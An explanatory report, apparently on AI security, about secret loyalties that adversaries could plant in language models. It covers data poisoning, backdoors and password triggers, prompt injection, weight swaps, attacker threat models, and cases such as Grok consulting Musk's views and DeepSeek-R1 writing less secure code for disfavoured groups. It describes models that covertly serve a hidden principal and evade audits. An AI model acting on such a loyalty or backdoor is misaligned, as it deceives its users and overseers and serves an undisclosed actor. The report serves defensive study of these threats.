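# Secret loyalties planted in AI systems by outside adversaries, and what they mean for trusting AI

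## Background: how an AI model is made and where an outsider can reach it

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, deliberately planted in an AI system, to advance the interests of one particular actor. The people who run, audit or use the system do not know about it. The system's builders could order one planted. An outside adversary, meaning an attacker with no legitimate role at the developer (a foreign state, a criminal group, a hostile supplier), has to find a point where the system takes in outside material. There are many such points, and attackers have more to gain from using one as people rely more on AI. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week.

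The systems in question are mostly large language models, which are programs that take in text and continue it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Claude Fable 5.1, released by the American company Anthropic in September 2026, is a convenient one to follow from start to finish because the company published a long account of it. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences in Anthropic's summary of the newer model's training. Anthropic keeps much of the detail private, so Olmo 3, a smaller model from the research institute Ai2, is a better guide to it. With *Olmo 3*, in November 2025, Ai2 made every stage of training public and the result traceable to its data.

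### Pretraining

Training begins with a very large amount of text. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the training data for Fable 5.1 combined publicly available material from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which is text that other AI models wrote. A crawler called ClaudeBot fetches web pages and skips those that require a password or sign-in. Anthropic then removes duplicates and filters the rest. The text at this stage can therefore come from almost anyone who can put up a web page, from firms that sell or publish datasets, and from the models that wrote the synthetic text.

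The model works through this text predicting each next token, and the training software keeps adjusting it to improve its predictions. For Olmo 3, Ai2 split the work into general pretraining, "midtraining" on more targeted data, and a final phase that lengthens the text the model can handle at once (Wolfe, *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*). The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but is not yet much of an assistant.

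An outsider can reach this stage without breaking into anything. Data poisoning means placing material in a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. For example, a pear enthusiast would be poisoning data if they published thousands of web pages calling the pear Iceland's national fruit, hoping that future models would repeat it.

Poisoning can leave a backdoor in a model, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. For example, a recipe assistant might answer in rhyme whenever somebody mentions a certain village, and normally otherwise.

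Attackers who work through the public web do not know whether their pages will get past the developer's filters or have the intended effect if they do. Banerjee and Aarne call the tactic "spray and pray", and Banerjee adds in a separate essay that later training has several chances to remove whatever got in. Public text has nonetheless left a working backdoor in at least one released model, apparently by accident. The training data for xAI's Grok 4 included posts on the social network X by a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, many of which showed ways around AI safeguards. Banerjee reports that a short phrase linked to Pliny's name was then enough to switch off Grok's safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne describe another case, involving the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, as a deliberate attack by Pliny through public code repositories. The intent behind these episodes is less certain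 than their effect, because Banerjee's earlier essay found no evidence that Pliny was poisoning repositories.

### Weights, and why nobody can read a goal off them

What comes out of pretraining is a file of numbers, the weights. A language model is a long chain of simple arithmetic: it turns tokens into lists of numbers, multiplies and adds them using the weights, passes the results on to the next layer, and ends with a probability for every token that might come next. Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. During training the software computes a loss, L = −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really followed. It then moves every weight w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

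w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. Developers train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, on trillions of tokens this way.

Unlike ordinary software, an AI model has behaviour that nobody wrote down. A programmer who wants a payroll program to divert a penny from each salary has to write an instruction to do it, and a colleague who reads the source code can find that instruction. A model's weights contain no such line. Each behaviour depends on many weights, which also contribute to other behaviours, so a loyalty to some foreign ministry would be spread across billions of numbers that look like all the others. Banerjee and Aarne make the same point about poisoning, noting that security tools can flag a change to code, whereas the effect of a poisoned example is mixed in with everything else the model has learned. Someone who holds the weights can run the model on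 any input and observe the result, but they cannot list the inputs on which it would misbehave, because there are far too many possible inputs to try.

Outsiders can sometimes trace a model's behaviour to its training data if the developer has published that data. In September 2026, Ai2 described how Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, used Ai2's open training data and tools to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. An outside researcher could not do the same for Fable 5.1, because its training mix is proprietary.

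### Post-training and safety testing

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Olmo 3 went through three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example requests with good answers. In preference training, it trains on pairs of answers, one better than the other. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and the software strengthens whatever earned a high score. Preferences and scores can come from people, another AI model, or an automatic check such as whether a program runs. Anthropic directs its post-training towards the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. It also uses crowd workers from outside data-work platforms to choose between answers and probe its models for weaknesses.

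Much less of the post-training data comes from the open web. Banerjee and Aarne conclude that poisoning it generally takes insider access, with exceptions such as the feedback buttons that any user can press. They also suspect that developers vet this data less strictly because developers expect attacks to come through public text.

The line between insiders and outsiders is blurry. Crowd workers on a contractor's platform and sellers of private datasets are not the developer's employees, so a hostile supplier might affect post-training data without anyone joining the company. The many organisations that fine-tune somebody else's model are even more exposed. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a piece of Microsoft security research, describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead to an attacker's code running on the victim's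 machine.

Before release, Anthropic tests whether the model could help build weapons or break into computers, whether it refuses harmful requests, and whether it misleads its users. Anthropic's staff run most of the tests, and outside evaluators such as the research organisation METR run others. Some of these evaluators receive versions without the harmlessness training. Testing does not change the model's weights, so this stage gives an outsider less to corrupt directly. It matters to an attacker mainly because a corrupted model has to pass the tests. Testers see only the behaviour their tests bring out, so they will miss a backdoor unless a test happens to include its trigger.

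### Deployment and use as an agent

Deployment puts the finished weights inside a product, and much of what users encounter comes from that product. Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with extra safeguards around biology and cybersecurity, and offers Mythos to vetted organisations with looser safeguards. It kept this arrangement for the next version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

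Another layer is the system prompt, text that the company running the product places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt of its own chat site improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. An intruder who could edit the system prompt could likewise change the model's behaviour without any training, although the operator could find the change by reading the prompt.

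Users supply the rest of the conversation, and any outsider can be a user. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model act against its safety training without changing the model's weights. For example, a quiz assistant trained to withhold the answers might reveal one if a player puts the question inside a bedtime story.

Some developers publish their models' weights, which anyone can then alter and redistribute. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, reports that over 9,000 models on Hugging Face have a label in their names showing that somebody has removed the tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. Removing refusals changes the weights, so a mismatch with the original would not tell a user whether a model also contained a backdoor.

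An agent is a model that software runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as searching the web or editing a file, and the software carries it out with a tool and returns the result to the model as text. This repeats until the task is finished. Many agents also have a memory, which is a set of notes that the software saves and shows to the model in later sessions. The system prompt, the user's request, a stranger's web page and last week's notes all reach the model as tokens. Developers train models to treat these sources differently, but models do not always do so.

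Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material a model reads, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. For example, a web page might contain white text on a white background with an instruction for any AI to end its summary with the word "banana", and a model summarizing the page would do so.

An outsider can reach a model most easily by planting instructions in text it reads as an agent, since an agent's work is largely reading what other people have written. Anthropic tests for these attacks separately in coding, computer use and browsing, and reports that Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of them. An injected instruction that is saved to an agent's memory could outlast the session in which the agent read it.

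### Stealing a model and altering one

Information security traditionally has three aims. Confidentiality means keeping information secret, and a thief who copies a model's weights defeats it. Integrity is the assurance that nobody has secretly altered the weights, the training data or the training systems. Availability means that the system works when people need it, and an attacker can defeat it by flooding the data centre with bogus traffic.

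A thief has to copy a very large file out of the owners' systems, and afterwards their model works exactly as before. Someone who wants to alter the model has to get something in, possibly only some web pages. If that succeeds, the owners will run the corrupted model themselves, with all the trust and access they would have given a sound one. Banerjee concludes that even perfect protection against theft would leave open whether somebody had tampered with the model or its data. He and Aarne consider integrity neglected compared with confidentiality and availability. Outages cost companies money straight away, so companies work to prevent them, and the research organisation RAND has published a framework for keeping weights from thieves. Banerjee and Aarne know of no equivalent framework for tampering.

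Crude tampering with the weights is fairly easy to spot. If an attacker adds random noise to them, the loss jumps, which developers can see by comparing the model with checkpoints they saved earlier. Banerjee would not be surprised if developers in a hurry skipped the comparison. He worries more about a swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned version elsewhere and puts it on the servers in place of the real one. Care over training data does not prevent this, but a checksum would help. A checksum is a short string computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different string, so the operator can check the weights on the servers against a recorded value. A checksum cannot help when the model was poisoned during training, because the official weights are themselves corrupted. It also does not help against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which leave the weights unchanged.

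### The term "secret loyalty"

The term entered AI debates in April 2025 through *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought on how a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a state. Secretly loyal AI was one of its three risk factors, along with AI workforces openly obedient to a single leader and exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Forethought was mainly worried about company bosses and mentioned foreign adversaries only as another possible source of secret loyalties. A chief executive might order an AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and that generation would do the same to its successors, until loyal systems were running military hardware.

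*Secretly loyal AIs threat vectors and mitigation strategies*, an October 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an attacker would gain nothing of value by planting a loyalty in Claude 4 Opus, a 2025 model, because the model was not capable enough to make use of it. A sensible attacker would wait until models could stage a coup, persuade people with superhuman skill, or instil loyalties in later models. Instilling loyalties would, according to the post, take roughly the abilities of a junior engineer and researcher who can see a project through.

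In 2026 researchers began to run experiments on secret loyalties. In February *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced 56 models with hidden behaviours for testing detection methods, and secret geopolitical loyalties were among the 14 kinds of behaviour. Outside attackers also received more attention. Banerjee and Aarne judged nation-states the most likely culprits, and Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* gives a foreign power with advanced hacking capabilities as its first example of an attacker. In May Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained openly available models to be loyal to a particular politician. A position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, urged the field to make the problem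 a priority, and *A research agenda for secret loyalties* summarised the work needed. A small organisation dedicated to the problem now exists, and it set out its plans and advertised for founding staff in *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties*.

These writers use the term "secret loyalty" in different ways. Banerjee and Aarne's "sophisticated secret loyalties" are models that scheme for an attacker across many kinds of situations and need no trigger. Lamerton and Roger's models favour a particular politician only when talking to a certain kind of user. A 2026 post, *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, argues that subtly favouring somebody is quite different from reasoning strategically on that person's behalf, and that the catastrophic cases require strategic reasoning.

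## What counts as a secret loyalty

Kwon and colleagues give the fullest definition in the position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* gives a shorter version, in which a model has a secret loyalty when somebody has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this. Kwon and colleagues call that actor the principal.

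Suppose a hotel chain pays a contractor to secretly add examples to a travel assistant's training data, and the assistant then steers undecided travellers towards the chain. The assistant's owner doesn't know about this. This is a minor secret loyalty, and changing one detail at a time shows what each part of the definition adds.

### The parts of the definition

An assistant that recommends a hotel chain only because its hotels have the most online reviews is biased, but it has no secret loyalty because nobody intended the bias. Whether a model has a secret loyalty depends partly on its history, so of two assistants with identical weights, only one might qualify. An auditor who finds favouritism in a model has to investigate the training data, the logs and the people involved to learn how it got there. The person who plants a loyalty can also be different from the person it favours. For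 example, an admirer could make a model loyal to a politician who never hears about it.

The abstract of the position paper leaves intention out, so on its wording an accident could count.

The principal has to be somebody in particular, such as a person, a company or a state. It can also be whoever holds a role, so a model loyal to whoever is mayor would transfer its loyalty when a new mayor took office. A cause does not count as a principal. A travel assistant with a general preference for trains would help the local railway company. But if the company sold its trains and bought coaches, that assistant would still recommend trains, while one loyal to the company would start recommending coaches.

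In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger tested whether models were loyal only to their chosen politician. They took conversations in which a model would urge a user with extreme views to act for that politician's benefit, and swapped in other politicians. Their main models, in three sizes, urged users to act for the wrong politician in at most 1 of 100 conversations. Another model, trained without any examples of when to hold back, did so in 19%, mostly for politicians with a similar profile to the intended one, so it had apparently become loyal to a type of politician.

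The vaguest part of the definition is what it means to advance someone's interests. For a hotel chain, more bookings is a fair summary. But a model loyal to a head of government might follow the person's instructions, pursue the person's current goals, or pursue what the person would want with better information. If a mayor wants a bridge built on ground that the model knows will not hold it, a model loyal to his instructions would help build it, while a model loyal to his wider interests might quietly obstruct it. Interests also change, so a model that served someone for years would need some way to track them.

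Definitions of a secret loyalty differ on who is unaware of it. Kwon and colleagues list operators, auditors and users. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* counts a loyalty as secret when other legitimate actors, including the AI's developer, do not know of it. The two definitions could disagree about a company whose whole management agrees to make its model favour the company and tells no customers. Kwon and colleagues' definition covers that case, but the essay's does not clearly cover it. The difference does not matter when an outside adversary plants the loyalty, because the developer is also deceived.

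### Activation breadth and action breadth

Secret loyalties differ in when they operate and in what the model does when they do. Kwon and colleagues treat these as two separate dimensions. Activation breadth ranges from loyalties that operate only on a narrow trigger set by the attacker to those where the model assesses every situation for itself. Action breadth ranges from one action fixed in advance to whatever the model judges would help the principal most.

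A backdoor with a fixed phrase is narrow in both when it activates and what it does. For example, an attacker might make a travel assistant name one particular hotel whenever it sees a certain made-up word. With a standing loyalty, which is broad in both respects, the assistant would look for opportunities in every conversation and choose whether to praise the hotel chain, leave out a rival's discount, or do nothing because somebody might notice.

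A loyalty can also be narrow in one dimension and broad in another. A password-triggered loyalty has narrow activation and broad action, since the model does nothing unusual until it sees the password and then uses its own judgment about what to do. The reverse would be an assistant that decides for itself when a traveller is wavering but always quotes the same slogan.

Lamerton and Roger's models fall between backdoors and full loyalties. They respond to a kind of user, whom they have to recognise from the conversation, so their trigger is broader than a phrase. They nearly always respond by encouraging the user, though the wording varies. Lamerton and Roger place backdoors, narrow loyalties and full loyalties on a single scale, which is simpler but doesn't separate the breadth of the trigger from the breadth of the behaviour.

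Narrow activation makes the behaviour hard for a tester to trigger, while narrow action makes it easier to recognise once it appears. A model with a standing loyalty could act on it in any test, but it may choose not to, and two acts on the principal's behalf may have nothing visible in common. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* expresses the most concern about loyalties that are broad on at least one dimension.

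Broad loyalties also require a more capable model. Banerjee and Aarne argue that the same poisoning technique may produce either a basic backdoor or a sophisticated loyalty, depending on the model's ability. On this view, data that gives one model a simple bias could give a more capable successor a goal to scheme for. Whether an attacker can actually train a broad loyalty into a model is a separate, experimental question.

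### Promoting, obeying and overrating

"Loyalty" covers at least three kinds of favouritism, which place different demands on a model and would look different to somebody searching for them.

A model may promote the principal's interests by working out what the principal wants and pursuing it, even at the expense of its users or its other goals. Such an assistant could help the hotel chain without ever hearing from it. Most of the catastrophic scenarios involve this kind of loyalty, because it leaves the planning to the model.

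A model may instead obey the principal more readily than anyone else. For example, it might give a rival hotel's guest list to the chain's manager but not to a stranger. It might also work harder on the manager's requests. Such a model has to recognise who is asking, but it doesn't have to work out what is good for the chain. It could identify the manager by a password, by facts only the manager would know, or by writing style. Each method is a weak point for the attacker, because a defender can pose as the manager and see how the model responds.

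Finally, a model may be biased in the principal's favor, so that it overrates the chain's hotels or accepts the chain's account of a dispute when the evidence points the other way. This requires no plan and no contact with the principal. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) describes how Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, rated Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and better at resurrection than Jesus Christ. Praise this absurd is easy to spot. A small, consistent bias in how a model weighs a company's statements could matter more, for example if a bank used the model to assess loans.

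One model could show all three. A tester who checks for only one, for example by impersonating possible principals and asking for favours, could miss a model that merely overrates its principal.

### Planted loyalties and accidental ones

Researchers worried about hidden goals in AI long before they worried about secret loyalties. Most of the earlier work concerns accidental misalignment, in which training leaves a model with goals that nobody intended. The two problems differ in whether somebody planted the goal and whether the goal is a loyalty.

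| | Loyalty to a particular actor | Another goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Planted** | A foreign agency poisons training data so that a model serves its government | An extremist poisons training data to spread an ideology |
| **Accidental** | Training rewards answers that suit a chief executive, and the model comes to favour him generally | Training leaves a model with a drive to avoid being switched off |

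Only the top left cell meets the full definition. Most discussion concerns that cell and the bottom right one, but the other two are possible. Another real episode involving Grok falls near the top right. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in its conversations, and *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports the company's explanation that somebody had made an unauthorised change. If so, somebody meant to alter what Grok told people, but there was no obvious principal.

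A developer can guard against intruders who try to plant a goal in a model, and may later find traces of an attack, such as altered logs or the poisoned data itself. Keeping intruders out does not prevent accidental misalignment, which comes from the developer's own training. But an intruder can study the developer's tests and keep adjusting the attack until a model passes them, which a training process does not do on purpose. The prospect of prison or retaliation may also deter an intruder.

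The attacker also has to give the model a specific goal. Almost any harmful hidden goal would hurt the developer, but the attacker gains only if the model has the intended one. Both could lose if the attacker hands power to supposedly loyal models that turn out to be pursuing something else.

A loyalty has consequences that other goals don't, whoever or whatever put it there. A model whose only goal was to produce as many paper clips as possible would have no use for people. A model loyal to a chief executive needs him alive because it serves his wishes, and it has some reason to avoid anything he would condemn. He can also help the model, since he has money, staff and legal authority and can act on its suggestions. Because a loyalty needs an identifiable principal, auditors also have a list of candidates to test. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* concludes from this and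 other differences that planted loyalties are the easier problem for defenders.

Accidental loyalties could arise from training data, where a model learns which company built it and who runs that company, and reads many stories in which people are loyal to their makers. An accidental loyalty is probably less dangerous than a planted one, since no principal is waiting to exploit it and a principal who learned of it might well report it. But if accidental loyalties turned out to be common, they would make planted ones harder to identify, because an investigator who found a model favouring some executive could no longer assume that anybody had done anything wrong.

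### Hard cases

In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked Grok for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and it searched Musk's posts on X before answering "Israel". The Decoder reported similar searches for questions about abortion and immigration, but none for a question about the best type of mango. The news agency AFP, in eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, saw the same behaviour with a question about colonising Mars.

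The specific actor is clearly Musk. Whether echoing his views advances his interests is arguable, though a public figure would plausibly benefit from it. The behavior seems unintended. Grok readily repeated its system prompt, which did not mention Musk and told the model to look for sources representing all sides. Willison guessed that Grok "knew" xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so turned to him when asked for its opinion. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok instead produced a long comparison of both sides. In another user's run, Grok found its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

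xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later. As Willison recorded, the company added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Outsiders cannot check whether anything in the training encouraged the habit. Nor was it well hidden: xAI had not announced it, but the searches appeared in the reasoning that Grok displayed to its users. On this evidence Grok 4 probably had an accidental loyalty, and a rather visible one.

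In February 2025, an employee added an instruction to the system prompt of an earlier version of Grok, telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Unlike the previous example, this was deliberate. It protected two named people, but it was not secret, because xAI leaves the prompt open to users, who found the line and complained. They could not have read the instruction if somebody had trained it into the weights instead. xAI removed the line and said that the employee had acted without approval and that Musk had played no part.

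**A bias in published rules.** Suppose the hotel chain owns the travel assistant and publishes a rule that the assistant suggests the chain's hotels first. This bias is deliberate and advances a specific actor's interests, but it is not secret. Kwon and colleagues treat such overt loyalties separately because governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with them. The disclosure must match the behaviour, however. The published rule would not cover the assistant inventing faults in rival hotels on the owner's orders.

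Telling people that a rule exists is also different from telling them when it applies. In June 2026 AI researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" because Claude Fable 5 silently limited its capabilities for them. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the company's retreat. The safeguards were no longer silent by June 11, according to an update to the post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026). The limits were deliberate, and users could not see when they applied. It is unclear whether they served any particular actor's interests, since the post presents them as a response to the risks of a more capable model.

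**Censorship that a state requires.** China's rules for generative AI services require them to "adhere to core socialist values" and prohibit content that could undermine national unity or incite subversion of state power. A developer that trains a model to comply does so deliberately, and the Chinese state and its ruling party benefit. The censorship is only partly secret. The rules are public, so an informed user can expect some censorship but can't predict which answers it will affect. Providers must also explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities, so the authorities may know more than users do.

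Banerjee and Aarne put systematic political bias in a separate category from backdoors and sophisticated loyalties, and consider it the least worrying. Evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking about sensitive subjects. Banerjee and Aarne think it is harder to remove, partly because developers struggle to trace it to particular training examples and partly because people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

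**DeepSeek-R1 and insecure code.** The American security company CrowdStrike found that irrelevant details about who the code was for could affect how often DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes giving the model 50 coding tasks with 121 combinations of these details, and running each task five times with each combination, for 30,250 responses. Another AI model graded the code, and was right about 91% of the time on a sample that a person had also graded. R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases without the details, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

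That is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. Each combination had 250 responses, so 68 programs were vulnerable, compared with about 48 at the usual rate. With 121 combinations, a few would come out high by chance. Uren suspects CrowdStrike picked its most striking results, because it gives no comparable figures for Taiwan or Hong Kong, or for other kinds of work in Tibet. CrowdStrike does report statistically significant effects for several terms, including Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the country's northwest.

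R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. It often drafted a detailed plan in its reasoning and then declined to carry it out. CrowdStrike ran the model without DeepSeek's app or any outside filter, so this behaviour came from the weights.

The refusals look like censorship added in training, but CrowdStrike does not know what causes the insecure code and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write it. One possible cause it suggests is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of behaviour changes a model's behaviour much more widely. In the best-known experiment, researchers trained models on insecure code, and the models began to argue that AIs should enslave humans. Training R1 to follow the party line might likewise have given it bad associations with certain groups and so made its code less secure.

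If CrowdStrike is right, nobody intended the flaws. The supposed principal would be the Chinese Communist Party, but the party probably doesn't gain from careless code in a Tibetan factory unless its agents know of the flaws and can use them. An earlier report of the finding, recorded in the OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), also lists Islamic State among the groups that received worse code. Many governments oppose Islamic State, so that result is weak evidence of loyalty to Beijing. Only secrecy is clearly present, since nobody warned R1's users that it wrote worse code for some groups.

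**A password that removes safeguards.** Forethought describes a backdoor that makes a model carry out any instruction, however harmful, that follows a password. The backdoor is deliberate and undisclosed, but the model has no principal, because the password works for anyone who has it, including someone who stole it from the attacker. A password-triggered loyalty would instead give the model a goal of its own, which it would pursue without further instructions.

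If only the attacker knows the password to a backdoor, a model that obeys whoever uses it behaves in practice much like one that obeys the attacker. Forethought considers this kind of backdoor much less worrying than a secret loyalty but possibly harder to defend against. An attacker could use it to take over the models that monitor for attacks, or to get help planting a secret loyalty in a later model.

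### Loyalty in a system without a lasting identity

A human agent stays loyal by remembering whose side they are on, but most conversations with a language model start without any memory of the last one, and thousands of copies of the model may be running at once. For these reasons, a reader of *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* objected that loyalty is hard to apply to such systems, and asked what the word means in operational terms.

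Lamerton and Roger offer an answer that involves no identity at all. They define a narrow secret loyalty as a measurable change in what a model is likely to produce. If A is the principal and c is the condition that activates the loyalty, then

P(output favours A | c, trained model) > P(output favours A | c, original model)

and without c the two models behave alike. They also require that the developer of the loyalty installed it before release, that the model does not reveal it, and that it does harm when active. A loaded die has no memory either, and it still favours six. The weights are the same at the start of every conversation, so a tendency stored in them returns each time without the model having to remember anything.

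This works less well for a standing loyalty. The model itself judges when to act, so there is no outside condition to compare against, and a model that is waiting for a better opportunity may show no change during testing. Researchers can still vary the principal and hold everything else fixed, for example by giving a model the same contract under two companies' names. They may have to do this in situations where favouring one company would actually benefit it.

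A secretly loyal model that sees only one conversation at a time can bias a recommendation or hide a flaw in a program, but it would struggle to carry out a plan lasting months. An agent that keeps notes between sessions would find this easier.

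## Who could attack, what access they need and what must go right for them

A hotel chain and a foreign intelligence service could both want a model that secretly works for them, but they would have very different means of getting one. Security analysts start from a threat model, which describes an attacker's goals, access, knowledge of the target and budget.

### Attackers and their aims

Banerjee and Aarne consider AI systems with goals of their own as possible attackers, along with three kinds of human attacker:

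| Attacker | Possible aims | Skill and budget | Likely way in | Cost of getting caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign state | Intelligence, military advantage, sabotage | Very high skill, few limits on money | Hacking, recruited employees, suppliers, deception | Diplomatic damage, sanctions |
| Employee | Ideology, a grievance, a foreign recruiter's orders | Knows the company's systems, but has only one person's resources | Their own access to training systems and data | Prosecution |
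| Terrorist organisation | A political cause, damage to an enemy's military | Moderate skill, small budget | Public data | Military retaliation, prosecution |

An employee belongs in a discussion of outside adversaries only if somebody outside the company has recruited them, which states have often done elsewhere.

Even a state has to choose its targets, because its best hacking tools rely on zero-days, flaws the software's makers do not know about. Each use risks revealing the flaw, so a state may save its zero-days for targets it values more.

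Some attackers would settle for sabotaging a model instead of planting a loyalty in it. For example, a state that had fallen behind might try to make a rival's model slower or less capable. Banerjee and Aarne expect ordinary performance tests to catch this fairly easily, and they doubt that states will try it until AI matters more to weapons and weapons development.

They also leave criminal groups off their list of main attackers, because ransomware and theft pay better for less effort. A gang could bias a model that investment funds use, buy the shares it favours and sell them after the price rises. But the gang would have to guess how closely traders follow the model, and regulators watch for unusual trades. This reasoning applies to the most advanced models. A criminal might find it well worth putting a backdoor in a smaller, freely available model to steal companies' passwords.

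### Levels of access

Anyone can publish a web page, and *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes web-scale poisoning as practical at modest cost. This access plausibly allows simple backdoors. Banerjee and Aarne say it is unclear whether it could produce a sophisticated loyalty, which may need more precise changes to the model's behaviour. The attacker also cannot test the model until it is released, when it is too late to correct a mistake.

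A company that sells training data knows who will use it and often what for, so it can target a particular stage of training, but it does not see the other data or the unfinished model. Bribing the crowd workers who compare a model's answers would be hard, because an attacker would have to find out who they are, recruit many of them and avoid leaving a trail of payments.

Supplying a whole model gives an attacker far more control. The attacker can train a loyalty directly into the weights, test it, and start again if it fails, all before the customer sees the model. Companies often build on other people's models. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues mention in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) that the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, though they do not suggest that anyone tampered with it. The attacker cannot control what the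 customer does to the model next. This route also does not reach developers who pretrain their own models, including the makers of the most capable ones.

An outsider with an engineer's stolen login can read what the engineer can read and perhaps change what the engineer can change. The ability to read may be more useful. In a scenario that Banerjee and Aarne set in 2028, Chinese operatives trick engineers into giving up their credentials, work out how the company filters its training data, and then fill public code repositories with material that will get through. The operatives never touch the training data inside the company, so nobody finds an unauthorised change there. Stolen credentials are less useful for changes that need a second person's approval, and an intruder has no good explanation ready if a colleague asks why the engineer was working at an unusual hour.

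A recruited employee can explain away suspicious work. For example, someone whose job is to test for secret loyalties can plant one and call it research. They also know which activity the company monitors. AI companies take this possibility seriously. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes a stock-market filing in which Anthropic reported that people using false identities had applied for jobs there, and warned that state-backed actors could put pressure on staff after they join. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for jobs that involve monitoring its own employees.

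In October 2026 the FBI arrested a Saudi employee of OpenAI over the alleged planting of a recording device at the company (Goswami, 2026, *Saudi national arrested over alleged planting of recording device at OpenAI*). The arrest is weak evidence of foreign spying. The Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026), reported that he did not face a charge of foreign espionage and that the government had not said whether he was acting for anyone else. A hidden microphone also collects secrets and does not change a model. To change one, an ordinary employee would have to get the altered version past colleagues and have it adopted as the company's main model.

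An attacker who can alter the weights themselves can skip most of this by swapping in a loyal copy after the real model has passed its tests. In January 2026 Forethought suspected that the leading companies did not reliably prevent such swaps, and thought that wherever they didn't, a swap was probably the easiest way to create a secretly loyal AI. An attacker with this access can also make changes that ordinary training would never produce. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* gives the examples of hiding a backdoor with cryptography and altering the weights so that later fine-tuning has little effect. The main limit is that a swapped model lasts only until the company replaces it or checks the files.

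More access gives an attacker more control but also more ways to get caught. An attacker who publishes a web page leaves far fewer traces inside the company than one who swaps the model, but has far less control over the result.

### Davidson's three attacks

Tom Davidson of Forethought worries most about three attacks, and he believes all three could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research.

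A model with a standing loyalty would pursue the attacker's goal all the time. If it were doing nearly all of a company's AI research, it could make sure later models had the same loyalty, and the attacker would not need to do anything more.

A password-triggered loyalty only activates if somebody gives the model the password. In Davidson's example, an insider puts it in the company's code or in the system prompt. Each copy of the model that reads it then passes it to the other copies it works with, until most copies serve the attacker and can tamper with the next model.

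In the third attack, the attacker uses a password to remove the model's safeguards, then orders it to help plant a secret loyalty in a later model.

Davidson thinks a password that removes safeguards is the easiest of the three to plant and much less worrying than either loyalty. The model only has to learn to stop refusing, and a person still has to plan the attack. A standing loyalty is probably the hardest to plant, because the model must judge for itself when to act and must hide its goal in every test. It is also potentially the most harmful, since it keeps working even if the attacker loses all access. A password-triggered loyalty falls between the two in difficulty and could do nearly as much harm as a standing one. It may be the most attractive of the three to a careful attacker, because the model has nothing to hide until it sees the password, and Davidson thinks it would be very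 hard to catch in an audit.

Delivering a password is easier for an insider, but an outsider may be able to do it without an insider's help. A coding agent reads files that strangers have written, and Zhan and colleagues assume in their experiments that an attacker can put a trigger in such a file. The attacker would still have to get the right copy of the model to read it. To reach the copies doing a company's own research, the attacker might have to get the file into software the company uses.

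### What has to go right

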